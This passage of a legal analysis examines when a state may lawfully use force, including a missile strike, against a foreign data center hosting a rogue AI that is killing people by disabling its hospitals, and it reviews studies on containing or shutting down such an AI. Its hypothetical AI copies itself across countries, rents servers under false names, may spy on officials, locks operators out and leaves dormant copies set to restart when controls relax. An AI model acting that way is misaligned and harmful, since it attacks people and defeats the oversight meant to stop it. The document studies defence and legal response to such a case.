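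V can telephone before it strikes, even though the outage is already killing people, because a call takes minutes and V needs some time to prepare a strike anyway. Gill and Tibori-Szabó would require V to have no feasible alternative to force, even after an attack has begun. Disconnection by the operator is a feasible alternative until V has reason to think it will not happen.

The argument would be stronger if the AI were about to do something much worse. Suppose V's investigators found that the AI would disable the safety systems of a chemical plant in an hour. V should still call H, in case the operator had a faster way to cut the connection, but V could not be expected to wait 6 hours for the result.

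Deeks worried that officials might warn a hacker, who could then quickly move the attack to servers in another country. A rogue AI might not need a warning, because if it can break into hospital systems, it may also be able to read the email of H's foreign ministry or the operator's internal messages, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone acts.

V could make that argument about almost any host, so accepting it would practically abolish the duty to ask. Deeks herself cautioned that too broad an exception would favor security over sovereignty. V can reduce the risk of alerting the AI by having its ambassador deliver the notice on paper and asking H to send an official to the campus. A surprise attack on H would also soon alert the AI, because the copies in C and D could notice that the ones in H had stopped responding.

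### Who can switch off the machines

An armed group's camp is usually either under the host's control or outside it, but control of a data center is divided. H's police control the ground, while the operator's staff know which customer is using which accelerator and can disconnect one without affecting the rest. The operator may also take instructions from managers in another country.

Foreign control of data centers is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects,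 with 5 percent of the investment. Leaving China aside, companies from the host country operated 10 percent, with 11 percent of the investment.

These figures are approximate. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers relied on public reports, which did not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. V may also have trouble identifying a data center's operator and lose hours finding out whom to call.

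If a foreign company operates the data center, V can also ask that company's home government for help. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law recognizes a state's claim to regulate its own companies abroad. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. A shutdown order might need a different legal basis, and the company might not obey it. But if the operator's parent company is in a country friendly to V, asking that country's government may work faster than asking H.

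If the operator is one of V's own companies, V may not need H's help. V could order the company to disconnect the AI, and would struggle to justify bombing a building that the company could have made safe. H's position would matter only if H stopped the company from complying, which would be strong evidence that H was unwilling.

Foreign control does not by itself make H unable, either. Suppose the operator's managers abroad refuse to disconnect the AI, and no minister in H has the legal power to overrule them. H's police could still enter the campus and cut its network cables, or shut off its power supply and backup generators. This would also take the other 38,000 accelerators offline, perhaps including some that H's banks and hospitals use. A government that could do this but considers the harm too great is closer to unwilling than unable.

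V should press H to take that step before it considers a strike, since cables are easier to replace than accelerators. According to Deeks, though, if the host's plan would cause collateral damage and the victim is confident that its own would cause none, the victim can credibly argue that the host is "unable" to stop the attack responsibly. This argument could support a precise remote operation against the AI's 2,000 accelerators, but not bombing the campus, which would do more damage than H's plan.

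### Whether any state is able to stop a capable AI

Gill and Tibori-Szabó describe three situations in which a state may be unable to stop an armed group. Its government may have collapsed, as in Somalia. The state may be too weak to confront the group, as Lebanon was with Hezbollah in 2006. Or it may have lost part of its territory, as Syria did to the Islamic State. In each case the government has lost physical control of the place the attacks come from. H has not lost that control, so V would have to argue for a new kind of inability, based on a lack of technical skill.

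Terranova predicts that armed groups will obtain AI weapons faster than governments can build defenses, and that some states, perhaps all, will be unable to stop attacks from their territory. The poorest countries would be the most exposed, since some still struggle to provide affordable internet access. Under the current doctrine, their weakness would give stronger states a reason to use force there. Terranova is concerned with people who use AI, for example to direct a swarm of drones into a crowd, but a rogue AI raises the same worry.

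The worry depends partly on how the task is defined. The doctrine concerns attacks from a particular territory, so V should ask only whether H can stop the copies of the AI there. Even a poor country with a functioning police force may be able to disconnect 2,000 accelerators at a known address. Finding and deleting every copy of a capable AI is much harder, and perhaps no government could do it. If that were the standard, every country with a copy on its servers would be "unable", including the most advanced ones.

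Some hosts would still fail, for example because the AI had locked the operator out of its own control systems and spread across so many customers' accounts that nobody could tell which accelerators to disconnect. H could then shut down the whole campus. But if the AI had spread through dozens of data centers in H, shutting them all down might take much of the country's internet offline. H might also be unable in the ordinary sense if an armed group held the area around the campus.

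### Terranova's proposal

Terranova would drop "unable" from the doctrine. A victim could use force only if the host was unwilling either to deal with the threat itself or to accept help. The host could refuse some of the help the victim offered, for example by allowing technical advisers but not foreign troops, as long as the help it accepted could reasonably be expected to defeat the threat.

This proposal gives a clear and sensible answer for the host that asks for help at hour 24. V must provide it and may not strike in the meantime. The proposal also gives H an incentive to ask early and removes much of the unfairness of bombing a country because it is poor.

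It does not remove inability completely, however. Terranova allows the victim to act further without the host's approval if the two states have tried a joint response and the victim decides that the help the host permitted was not enough. Suppose H lets V's engineers into the campus at hour 25 and they have achieved nothing by hour 31. H has accepted help and is still willing, but V could strike on the ground that the help had failed. In effect, V would again be deciding for itself that H is unable to deal with the threat.

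A data center might also stand in a country whose government has collapsed, where nobody has the authority to accept or refuse help. Terranova's version would either leave the victim without a remedy or treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. Deeks's version describes that case more accurately by calling the host unable.

Terranova's proposal is therefore better as a required step in the test than as a replacement for it. V should have to offer help and give that help a fair chance to work before calling any host unable. States could adopt this requirement without agreeing to rewrite the doctrine, and it fits Deeks's preference for cooperation.

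If states keep the word "unable", Terranova proposes that the victim should show, with facts, that it is better able than the host to stop the threat, for example in its Article 51 letter to the Security Council. She would not make this an absolute condition, because the comparison may be uncertain. V would still find it awkward, because its air force's greater ability to destroy the campus does not prove that V is better able to stop the AI. If V's own engineers could not disconnect the AI with H's full cooperation, V would have to explain why a missile would do better.

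### A host that wants to keep the AI

H may have reasons to leave the AI running. The AI pays rent for 2,000 accelerators and may also do useful work in H, such as managing a port or designing medicines. H might tell V that it regrets the deaths but cannot do without these services.

Gill and Tibori-Szabó associate unwillingness with complicity between the host and the group that falls short of control. They also quote the Bethlehem principles, which concern whether the host is unwilling to "effectively restrain" the attacker. H could argue that it is not an accomplice because it never wanted the AI to attack anyone, but its motive makes little difference on that wording. A government that knows about the attacks, could stop them and chooses to keep the benefits is unwilling.

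H does not have to delete the AI, though. V is entitled to have the attacks stop, and H might stop them by cutting the AI's connections to the outside world while letting it continue its work inside the country. V should accept that plan if H lets independent engineers check that the connections are closed and agrees to shut the AI down if it finds another way out. Given what the AI has already done, V could reasonably reject a plan that relied on the AI's promise to stop the attacks.

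A short delay can be reasonable too. If the AI runs equipment in H's own hospitals, switching the AI off without warning could kill patients. H might need a few hours to move them to other systems, and V could hardly call H unwilling for trying to prevent the same kind of deaths that V had suffered. H would have to set a time for the shutdown and keep to it.

### Judging C and D separately

V must also decide what to do about the copies in C and D. In her 2013 article, Deeks wrote that a victim must consider whether force is necessary in the particular country where it wants to act. V therefore cannot use H's refusal to justify a strike on C. It has to notify C and D, share evidence with each and judge each response separately.

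C might disconnect its copies in 5 hours, D might ask for help, and H might refuse to act. V would then have a possible claim against H only, even if the copies in D were doing more damage by then. C's quick response would also make it harder for H to argue that the evidence was too weak or the task too difficult.

V needs to apply the test only to countries whose servers host the AI, not to every country its traffic passes through. Deeks distinguishes servers that host an attack from public networks that merely carry it. Drawing on the law of neutrality, she assumes that a state need not stop others from using its public networks to carry an attack. This keeps the number of states V must assess manageable, although the AI could increase it at any time by renting servers in another country.

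V has one good reason to coordinate the three requests. If H disconnects its copies at hour 10 and the copies in C and D notice, they may spread to new countries. V could ask all three governments to act at the same time, perhaps at hour 12. If H was ready at hour 10 but waited at V's request, V could not count those 2 hours against H.

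## Testing whether a strike is necessary and proportionate

Even if H refuses to act at hour 24 and V has good grounds for calling it unwilling, V may bomb the campus only if the strike is necessary and proportionate. Customary law imposes both limits on every use of force in self-defense. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini 2026) reduces them to two questions. Could V reasonably defend itself without armed force? If not, does the purpose of defense justify the way V uses force and the damage it causes?

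V has to keep asking both questions for as long as it uses force, because the answers would change if H gave in while V's aircraft were on their way. Necessity in self-defense is separate from the plea of necessity, which is an excuse for breaking an obligation. The law of armed conflict also has its own rule on harm to civilians.

### Force as a last resort

According to Roscini, V does not have to try every peaceful measure before using force if it could reasonably expect those measures to fail. He also cites the view that once an attack is under way, there is an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate. V would rely on that presumption while people were dying in its hospitals. But the presumption makes most sense for an invasion, which usually only force can stop. Here the operator's staff could end H's part of the attack in 6 hours, so V should be ready to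 explain why nobody can make them do it.

V keeps its right to self-defense while it traces the attack or negotiates with H, but may lose that right if the attack ends before V strikes. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found the American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. If H disconnected the AI at hour 10 and C and D did the same, but V still bombed the campus at hour 40, the strike would look like a reprisal.

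V must also consider what it can do at home. O'Meara (2025) counts firewalls, software repairs and similar defenses among the alternatives to force in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*. These defenses rule out force only if they can stop the attack reliably and completely, which is a hard standard for a hospital network under attack to meet. V's engineers should still check whether the AI has left code inside the hospitals' computers. If that code runs without instructions from H, destroying the campus will not restore the hospitals' systems.

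### Two readings of proportionality

On one reading, V's response must roughly match the attack in scale. *Oil Platforms* gives this reading some support. The Court held that an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft was disproportionate to the mining of one American warship, which did not sink and lost none of its crew.

Proportionality can be judged by comparing the response with the scale of the attack or with what is needed to stop it. In *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013), Kretzmer calls the first test "tit for tat" and the second "means-end", and considers the second more appropriate. Roscini and most scholars agree, because a strict comparison of scale could deny a state the only defense that works. Scale still matters as evidence, since a response far larger than the attack suggests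 that the state wanted to punish someone.

The means-end test usually gives the victim more freedom, but it might be harder for V to meet. Under the first test, V could weigh 30 deaths against the loss of a building and its contents, and might succeed if the strike killed few people. Under the means-end test, V has to explain why it could not stop 2,000 accelerators without destroying the other 38,000.

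Kretzmer also points out that lawyers disagree about what a defending state may try to achieve. If V may only halt the current attack, cutting the AI's connections is enough. If V may also protect itself against later attacks by the same enemy, it could insist on deleting the copies of the AI stored on the campus.

Under either test, V's whole response counts, including the damage it does to other states. Many of the campus's customers may be foreign, so their losses count too. O'Meara explains that proportionality limits the total amount of force, not the choice between conventional and cyber weapons.

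### Six ways to stop the AI in H

V and those willing to help it have at least six options, listed here from the least forceful to the most:

| Means | Effect on the AI in H | Effect on others | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator disconnects the AI | Stops all 2,000 accelerators within 6 hours | Little or none | The operator refuses, or the AI has locked it out |
| Companies revoke the AI's accounts | Ends its rentals and payments | Little or none | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
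| Network providers isolate the campus | Cuts the AI off from V | Could take all 40,000 accelerators offline | The providers miss a connection |
| V disables the accelerators remotely | Stops up to 2,000 | None if the operation is precise | V cannot get in, or the AI repairs the damage |
| V's soldiers raid the campus | Stops 2,000 if they find the right machines | People may die in fighting with guards or police | H resists |
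| V destroys the campus with missiles | Destroys 2,000 | Destroys 38,000 other accelerators and may kill staff | The copies in C and D keep attacking |

The first three involve no military force, and H's refusal still leaves some of them available. The bank that handles the AI's rent and the companies that carry the campus's international traffic may be outside H. V should contact the bank and the companies at hour 0, when it notifies H, so that it knows by hour 24 whether they can help.

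These measures may not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes six escalating responses, from monitoring to cutting a data center off from the electricity grid. It warns that isolating a site from the network requires reaching many private companies, and that leaving even one path open is a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". However, a developer's shutdown procedure may not reach copies already running on someone else's machines.

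If V bombed the campus's power lines to spare the building, it could black out a nearby town without stopping the AI. Colgan and colleagues found that in two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

H's refusal may also have a legal cause. Colgan and colleagues concluded that even in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power quickly. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that July. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. If H's ministers cannot lawfully order a shutdown, V should ask whether a court in H could order one within hours.

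If peaceful means fail, a remote operation against the AI's 2,000 accelerators is the best of V's own options, because it could spare everyone else on the campus. It might not count as force if it only switched the machines off. But V would need a tool that does not spread beyond those machines. O'Meara argues that a program that copies itself into other people's systems will normally fail the test of necessity, because V cannot direct it at the attacker alone.

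Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, would give a victim state some leeway in judging proportionality if it takes every feasible precaution. These include mapping the network beforehand and helping to repair any damage to third parties. He acknowledges that the law is only moving toward requiring such precautions. Even so, a record of them would help V show that it had taken care.

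A raid is more dangerous for V's soldiers than a missile strike, but the soldiers could unplug the right machines and leave the rest running. Roscini quotes the principle that a state may not use its more destructive weapons if lesser ones would achieve the same defensive aim. This principle favors a raid if it has a realistic chance of success. V could reject a raid if H's air defenses would probably stop the helicopters, or if V could not tell which machines to unplug.

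V should therefore use missiles only if it has evidence that each of the other five means would fail or take too long. It would also have to limit its targets. Roscini writes that when the attacker is a non-state actor, force must not fall on the host state's infrastructure unless the attacker also uses it. The AI does use the campus, but only 5 percent of the accelerators there. If those accelerators were all in one building, V would have a much better case for hitting that building than for destroying the whole campus.

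In *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions*, Green and Waters argue that the law of self-defense itself requires a military target, independently of any similar rule in the law of armed conflict. V would have to satisfy both bodies of law.

### What a missile strike would achieve

How much a strike on H would achieve depends on whether C and D have already disconnected their 500 accelerators each:

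| Situation in C and D | AI's accelerators before the strike | After the strike | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies still running | 3,000 | 1,000 | 67 percent |
| One country has disconnected its copy | 2,500 | 500 | 80 percent |
| Both countries have disconnected their copies | 2,000 | 0 | 100 percent |

In every row, the strike also destroys 19 of other customers' accelerators for each one the AI was using.

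V's case for striking H is therefore strongest after C and D have cooperated, because only a strike made then could disable the last computers known to be running the AI. V should get C and D to disconnect their copies before the strike or at the same moment.

The number of accelerators is only a rough guide to the harm. The outage kills an average of 7.5 people a day. If deaths fell in proportion to the AI's computing power, removing two-thirds of its accelerators would save 5 lives a day. But if 1,000 accelerators are enough to keep the hospitals offline, the strike would save nobody.

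The AI could also rent new machines. On the same assumption, the strike would have saved about 5 people if the AI replaced the lost 2,000 machines after one day, and about 50 if it needed ten days. V would have to weigh that number against the staff who died on the campus and any patients in H whose hospitals depended on the campus's computers.

### Force that only reduces or delays the attack

H could argue that a strike that leaves 1,000 accelerators running is not necessary, because it does not stop the attack. The idea that necessary force must protect the victim effectively gives this argument some support. Colgan and colleagues make the similar practical point that cutting off an AI's electricity will probably fail if the AI can move to other computers faster than the authorities can find it and order a shutdown.

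V replies that self-defense has never required a single strike to end a war. An air force may shoot down ten of thirty bombers even though the other twenty will get through. If V had to end the whole attack at once, an attacker could take away V's right of self-defense by spreading to more countries. Roberto Ago, who reported to the International Law Commission on state responsibility, described the aim of self-defense as repelling an attack and preventing it from succeeding. Force that saves many lives, or gives V's engineers time to rebuild the hospitals' systems, can serve that aim.

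V has the better argument if it can show that a strike would bring a real benefit. It should estimate how much the strike would weaken the attack, how soon the AI could recover, and what V would do with the time gained. A two-day delay is valuable if D needs that time to disconnect its copy, but much less valuable if V has no further plan.

A strike meant to warn other host states or to satisfy an angry public at home would not qualify as self-defense, which does not cover punishment. Bombing a data center would also make little sense as punishment for an AI that has copies elsewhere.

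### Options if the AI had spread around the world

V knows where its attacker is, but *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND study, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

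The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. A data center's walls might protect its equipment, while the pulse could wreck the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

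The second option is to shut down the internet. One method is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. American organizations run nine of the twelve groups of these servers, but a capable AI could bypass them by using the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic, which would require control of many firms outside the United States. Physically disconnecting all networks is unrealistic because they meet at more than 1,000 exchange points. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

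The third option is to release specialized AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would multiply and use up the rogue AI's computing resources, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI. He thinks these tools are more likely to work, but they do not yet exist and could also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, and sets aside missile strikes because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale, so his finding does not show that a strike on one campus would fail.

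The study does not assess legality, but all three options would clearly be excessive for V, whose attacker runs at three known addresses. Vermeer writes that when authorities can identify the targets, cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. The answer might differ if the AI threatened V's survival. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in such an extreme case. Even then, V would need reason to believe the pulse would work, and Vermeer thinks nobody can know its effects without setting one off.

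### Gruetzemacher's three classes

For less extreme incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of containment, matched to the severity of the incident:

- **Class 0** covers targeted measures that disrupt no more than a single data center.
- **Class 1** covers wider restrictions, such as shutting down groups of computers or parts of a network.
- **Class 2** covers emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power, at a cost that could itself be catastrophic.

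Disconnecting the AI in H would be a Class 0 measure. Acting in H, C and D together would probably be Class 1, although Gruetzemacher thought an incident was unlikely to involve only two or three data centers.

Like proportionality, the scheme requires a graver threat for more drastic measures. But it grades measures by their cost and severity, regardless of which government carries them out. If H's operator shuts down the campus, that is a Class 0 measure and raises no question about the use of force. If V destroys the same campus with missiles, the effect on the AI is similar, but V has used force against H. Because Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside, V could use his scheme to choose a measure but not to justify carrying it out abroad.

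Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it. A contained AI might have hidden pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that would restart it when there are signs in the news that governments are relaxing their controls. He would therefore keep restrictions in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

V cannot apply that advice to military force, because the law of self-defense requires V to stop using force once it has repelled the attack. H could restrict the campus's network connections for months under its own law, but V could not keep bombing data centers just because a dormant copy might exist somewhere.

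### Reporting to the Security Council

Article 51 requires V to report the strike to the Security Council immediately, but the report is not a request for permission, and V does not have to wait for a reply. The Council's silence would not make the strike lawful.

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that reporting is not a condition of the customary right of self-defense. The United States had not reported its measures, and the Court added that a failure to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was defending itself. In *Armed Activities*, the Court noted that Uganda had not reported the events it regarded as self-defense. Failing to report would therefore not by itself make V's strike unlawful, but it would breach the Charter and weaken V's case.

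The duty to report also covers a remote operation if V justifies it as self-defense. V might prefer to keep the operation secret to protect its methods or avoid embarrassing H. It could leave technical details out of the letter, but it could not easily conceal the whole operation and later rely on Article 51. An ally that joins in collective self-defense should also report its own measures.

A useful letter would describe the deaths and the evidence that the AI was on the campus. It would give the times of V's requests to H and H's replies, explain why the less forceful means would not work, and state what V had hit and whether the operation was over. V should prepare most of this before the strike, since it needs the same information to decide whether the strike is lawful.

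Roscini argues that Security Council measures suspend a state's right of self-defense only if they are effective, whatever form they take. If the Council ordered H to disconnect the AI and H obeyed, V would have to stop using force in H. If the Council only expressed concern, or a permanent member vetoed the order, V could continue as long as its force remained necessary and proportionate.

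## Checking whether the data center is a lawful target

Even a necessary and proportionate strike is illegal if V picks the wrong target. The law of armed conflict, which regulates how states fight, applies separately from the rules on when they may use force. It binds a state defending itself as strictly as the state that attacked it, so a valid self-defense claim under Article 51 would not excuse V for bombing a civilian building.

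### The targeting rules

The law of armed conflict recognizes only two kinds of object. V may attack military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object that it may not attack. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective:

1. The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
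2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" refers to what the object is doing now, and "purpose" to its intended future use. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but the definition is also customary law. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that customary rule binding in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups.

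Two further rules protect civilians when the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This test is narrower than proportionality in self-defense, which covers V's response as a whole. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and normally to warn of an attack that may affect civilians.

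### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Before 2026, governments had little reason to apply these rules to a commercial data center. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28 of that year, and Iran responded with drone and missile attacks, including on neighboring states. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The company said that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (The National, 2026).

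Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region, according to Fortune (2026). In September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

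Iran's explanation changed over time. State television first said the aim was to identify "the role of these centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept (2026) reported that on March 11 a news agency close to the government published a list of dozens of sites it called enemy technology infrastructure, including Microsoft and Google data centers. After Iran claimed new strikes on Oracle and Amazon sites in April, its Revolutionary Guards called the strikes a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

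Neither explanation is a good legal reason for a strike. An attacker has to establish what a building is used for before bombing it, and a wish to retaliate does not turn a civilian building into a military objective. Iran would have needed evidence that its enemies' forces were using these data centers or were going to.

No such evidence is public. The American military uses AWS, but American rules generally require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises, as the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt point out in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They thought sensitive American use of the Gulf sites unlikely, though they could not exclude use by other armed forces.

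### Where the lawyers disagree

Klonowska and Schmitt wrote that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no military was using the data centers or almost certain to use them, but they did not give a final verdict. Moffet and Travers went further in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the blog Opinio Juris, and called the strikes likely war crimes.

The two articles also differ on data centers that armed forces share with civilians. Moffet and Travers argue that bombing one may be indiscriminate even if a military is using it, because a missile cannot hit only particular servers. They rely on a rule in *Tallinn Manual 2.0* about cyberattacks that hit a whole data center when a more focused attack was possible. That rule does not clearly cover an attacker that lacks a more precise means of attack.

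Klonowska and Schmitt describe the more common position, that the whole building becomes a military objective once part of it meets the definition. The United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers inside separately when judging proportionality, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC does count them, and would also require the attacker to spare them if feasible.

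Backups cause another disagreement. If a military keeps copies of its data in five places, destroying one may achieve very little. Three analyses deal with this differently:

- UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that lawyers must assess the military advantage independently of any backups.
- The Just Security analysis accepts that there is still a definite advantage, but a smaller one, so the attack can justify less harm to civilians.
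- In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu argue that backups may remove the advantage altogether, in which case the server is not a military objective.

The Just Security approach is the most practical because an attacker must consider possible backups but does not have to prove that none exists. The Gulf strikes showed that backups can fail. Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails, but The Stack reported that two UAE zones were down at once.

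Alcala and Nasu take a broader view of intended future use. They think a military contract can be enough evidence of it, and that unusually powerful computers may qualify as lawful targets before any armed force has used them. Klonowska and Schmitt say the particular building must serve the military or be certain to do so, whether or not there is a contract.

### Why the precedent is weak

The Gulf strikes took place during a war between states, and Iran said its targets were helping an enemy's military. V is not at war with H, and nobody claims H's armed forces are using the AI.

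More recent strikes do not fill this gap, because they were also attacks by one state on another in an existing war. In October 2026, Russia hit four Ukrainian data centers and said it wanted to disrupt military logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Ukraine then struck three data centers of the technology company Yandex and others serving a bank and a social network, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

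The cases are more useful as evidence of civilian harm. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) found that the Yandex outages had affected airport websites and glucose monitors. V's planners could easily miss such effects if they only checked the operator's customer list for hospitals.

### Whether a strike starts a conflict with H

An armed conflict between states begins when one uses armed force against another. In the ICRC's view, force on a state's territory without its consent is enough, even if the attacker targets only a non-state group. Some lawyers would disagree and say that V was in conflict only with the group, as long as V left H's own people and property alone.

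The disagreement would matter if V's soldiers entered the campus and unplugged 2,000 accelerators without fighting H's police, but much less if V leveled the campus, because the strike would also destroy other people's property. Klonowska and Schmitt treated Iran's bombing of commercial sites in the UAE and Bahrain as undeniably starting a conflict with both states, although neither had been fighting Iran.

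V should therefore expect the law of armed conflict to apply between it and H from the first missile. V's air bases would then be military objectives for H. If H lacked the means to disconnect the AI and invited V to act, no such conflict would arise as long as V stayed within the terms of the invitation.

### Whether V can be in a conflict with an AI

A state can also be in an armed conflict with a non-state group. In a 1995 decision in *Tadić*, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organized armed group. Later judgments considered how intense the fighting was and whether the group showed signs of organization, such as a command structure, discipline and the ability to coordinate operations.

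A rogue AI fits this test poorly. Its copies may coordinate better than any militia, but it has no commander and no members who could be disciplined or ordered to spare civilians and care for prisoners. The violence in V is serious, but it has lasted only four days and there has been no exchange of fire. The Tallinn experts thought that cyber operations alone would start such a conflict only in exceptional cases.

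V could reply that the organization requirement exists to separate armed conflict from riots and ordinary crime, and that an AI's campaign against a national power grid is clearly neither. This is a sensible argument for extending the law, but no court or government appears to have accepted it. V's lawyers should therefore assume that V is probably not in an armed conflict with the AI.

### What counts as "military action"

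The answer affects whether the AI's accelerators can be a military objective at all, because the definition requires a contribution to "military action":

| Conflict | Whose military action matters | Status of the AI's accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| V against H only | That of H's armed forces | Civilian, unless H's forces use them or intend to |
| V against the AI as an armed group | The AI's attacks on V | Possibly a military objective |
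| No armed conflict, for example after a remote shutdown that damages nothing | None | The targeting rules do not apply, though other law may |

The first row is the most likely if V uses missiles. V would start a conflict with H by bombing the campus, and the campus would be a civilian object in that conflict. If other states accepted the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, V might be able to defend the strike under Article 51 and still violate the law of armed conflict.

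V could try to avoid this by relying on the broad view of Alcala and Nasu. A campus with 40,000 accelerators is the sort of powerful computing site that H's army might want in a war. But V would be attacking because of the AI, and H's army had no use for the campus until V's strike began the war. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that such sites are lawful targets.

V would do better to reuse its argument about the armed attack and say that the AI's operations are military action because of what they do. The accelerators would then be military objectives because of their current use, whether or not the AI has a commander.

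The main objection is that "military" would then mean little more than "dangerous". V can partly answer it by limiting its argument to operations that look deliberate and would count as attacks if people carried them out. V would still be proposing a new reading of the definition, and the data theft would not qualify even on that reading.

V must also show a definite military advantage. If the copies on the 1,000 accelerators in C and D could keep V's hospitals offline by themselves, Alcala and Nasu's approach might rule out the strike at this stage. On UNIDIR's approach, those copies would not affect the campus's status. On the Just Security approach, they would leave V with a small advantage that could justify only very little civilian harm.

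### Checking that the AI is still there

Even if V wins all these arguments, it must still verify that the data center will be hosting the AI when the missile arrives. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that the legality of attacking a data center depends on what the specific facility is doing "at the specific moment".

Checking whether a data center is a lawful target is difficult with any cloud service. Buzatu (2026) explains in *Bombing Clouds* that providers can move work between locations and that outsiders cannot easily see what runs where. The law presumes that a building is civilian if doubt remains, and the secrecy of cloud systems makes doubt hard to remove. An AI that rents machines under false names would make doubt even harder to remove.

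Evidence from hour 0 would therefore be too old for a strike at hour 40. V would need recent network traffic, the operator's records or a source inside the campus. H's refusal to cooperate may show that H is unwilling to act, but not which building the AI is using. V must also call off a strike already under way if it learns that the AI has moved.

### Weighing the other 95 percent

How many civilian machines V has to consider depends on where the AI is running. Suppose the campus has eight separate buildings with 5,000 accelerators each, and suppose the AI's accelerators do count as military objectives:

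| Location of the AI | Buildings V could target | Other accelerators that count: American and Israeli view | Other accelerators that count: ICRC view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 in one building | One | 0 | 3,000 |
| 250 in each building | Up to eight | 0 | 38,000 |

If the AI is in one building, the other seven remain civilian objects and V may not aim at them under either view. If it has spread through all eight, the American and Israeli view could make the entire campus a lawful target without counting any of the 38,000 other accelerators as civilian damage. Other customers' machines would then lose their legal protection only because the AI rented space next to them. The ICRC's view suits this case better, because those customers had no say in who rented that space.

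The services that run on the machines matter more than the machines themselves. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that under both views an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect deaths, injuries and physical damage. If H's hospitals keep patient records on the campus and some patients would probably die without those records, V must count those deaths.

The loss of banking services usually does not count. In the Just Security analysis, people in Dubai who could not reach their accounts suffered an inconvenience, which would matter only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a system's loss of function can count by itself, and whether data is an "object" that the law protects. It is therefore uncertain whether the loss of years of records at H's banks would count.

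There is no formula for comparing the two sides. If deaths fall in proportion to the AI's computing power, as assumed earlier, a strike that set the AI back by two days would save about 10 people in V. If V expected 15 patients in H to die because an ambulance service lost its dispatch system, V would have great difficulty defending the harm as proportionate. If the service could switch to a backup within minutes, the strike would be much easier to defend.

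V cannot know which essential services run on the campus without asking, so it should request a list in its first notice to H. H would have reason to exaggerate their number once it feared a strike, but V can check some claims against public contracts and network records. V should not assume that a service is unimportant just because H did not mention it.

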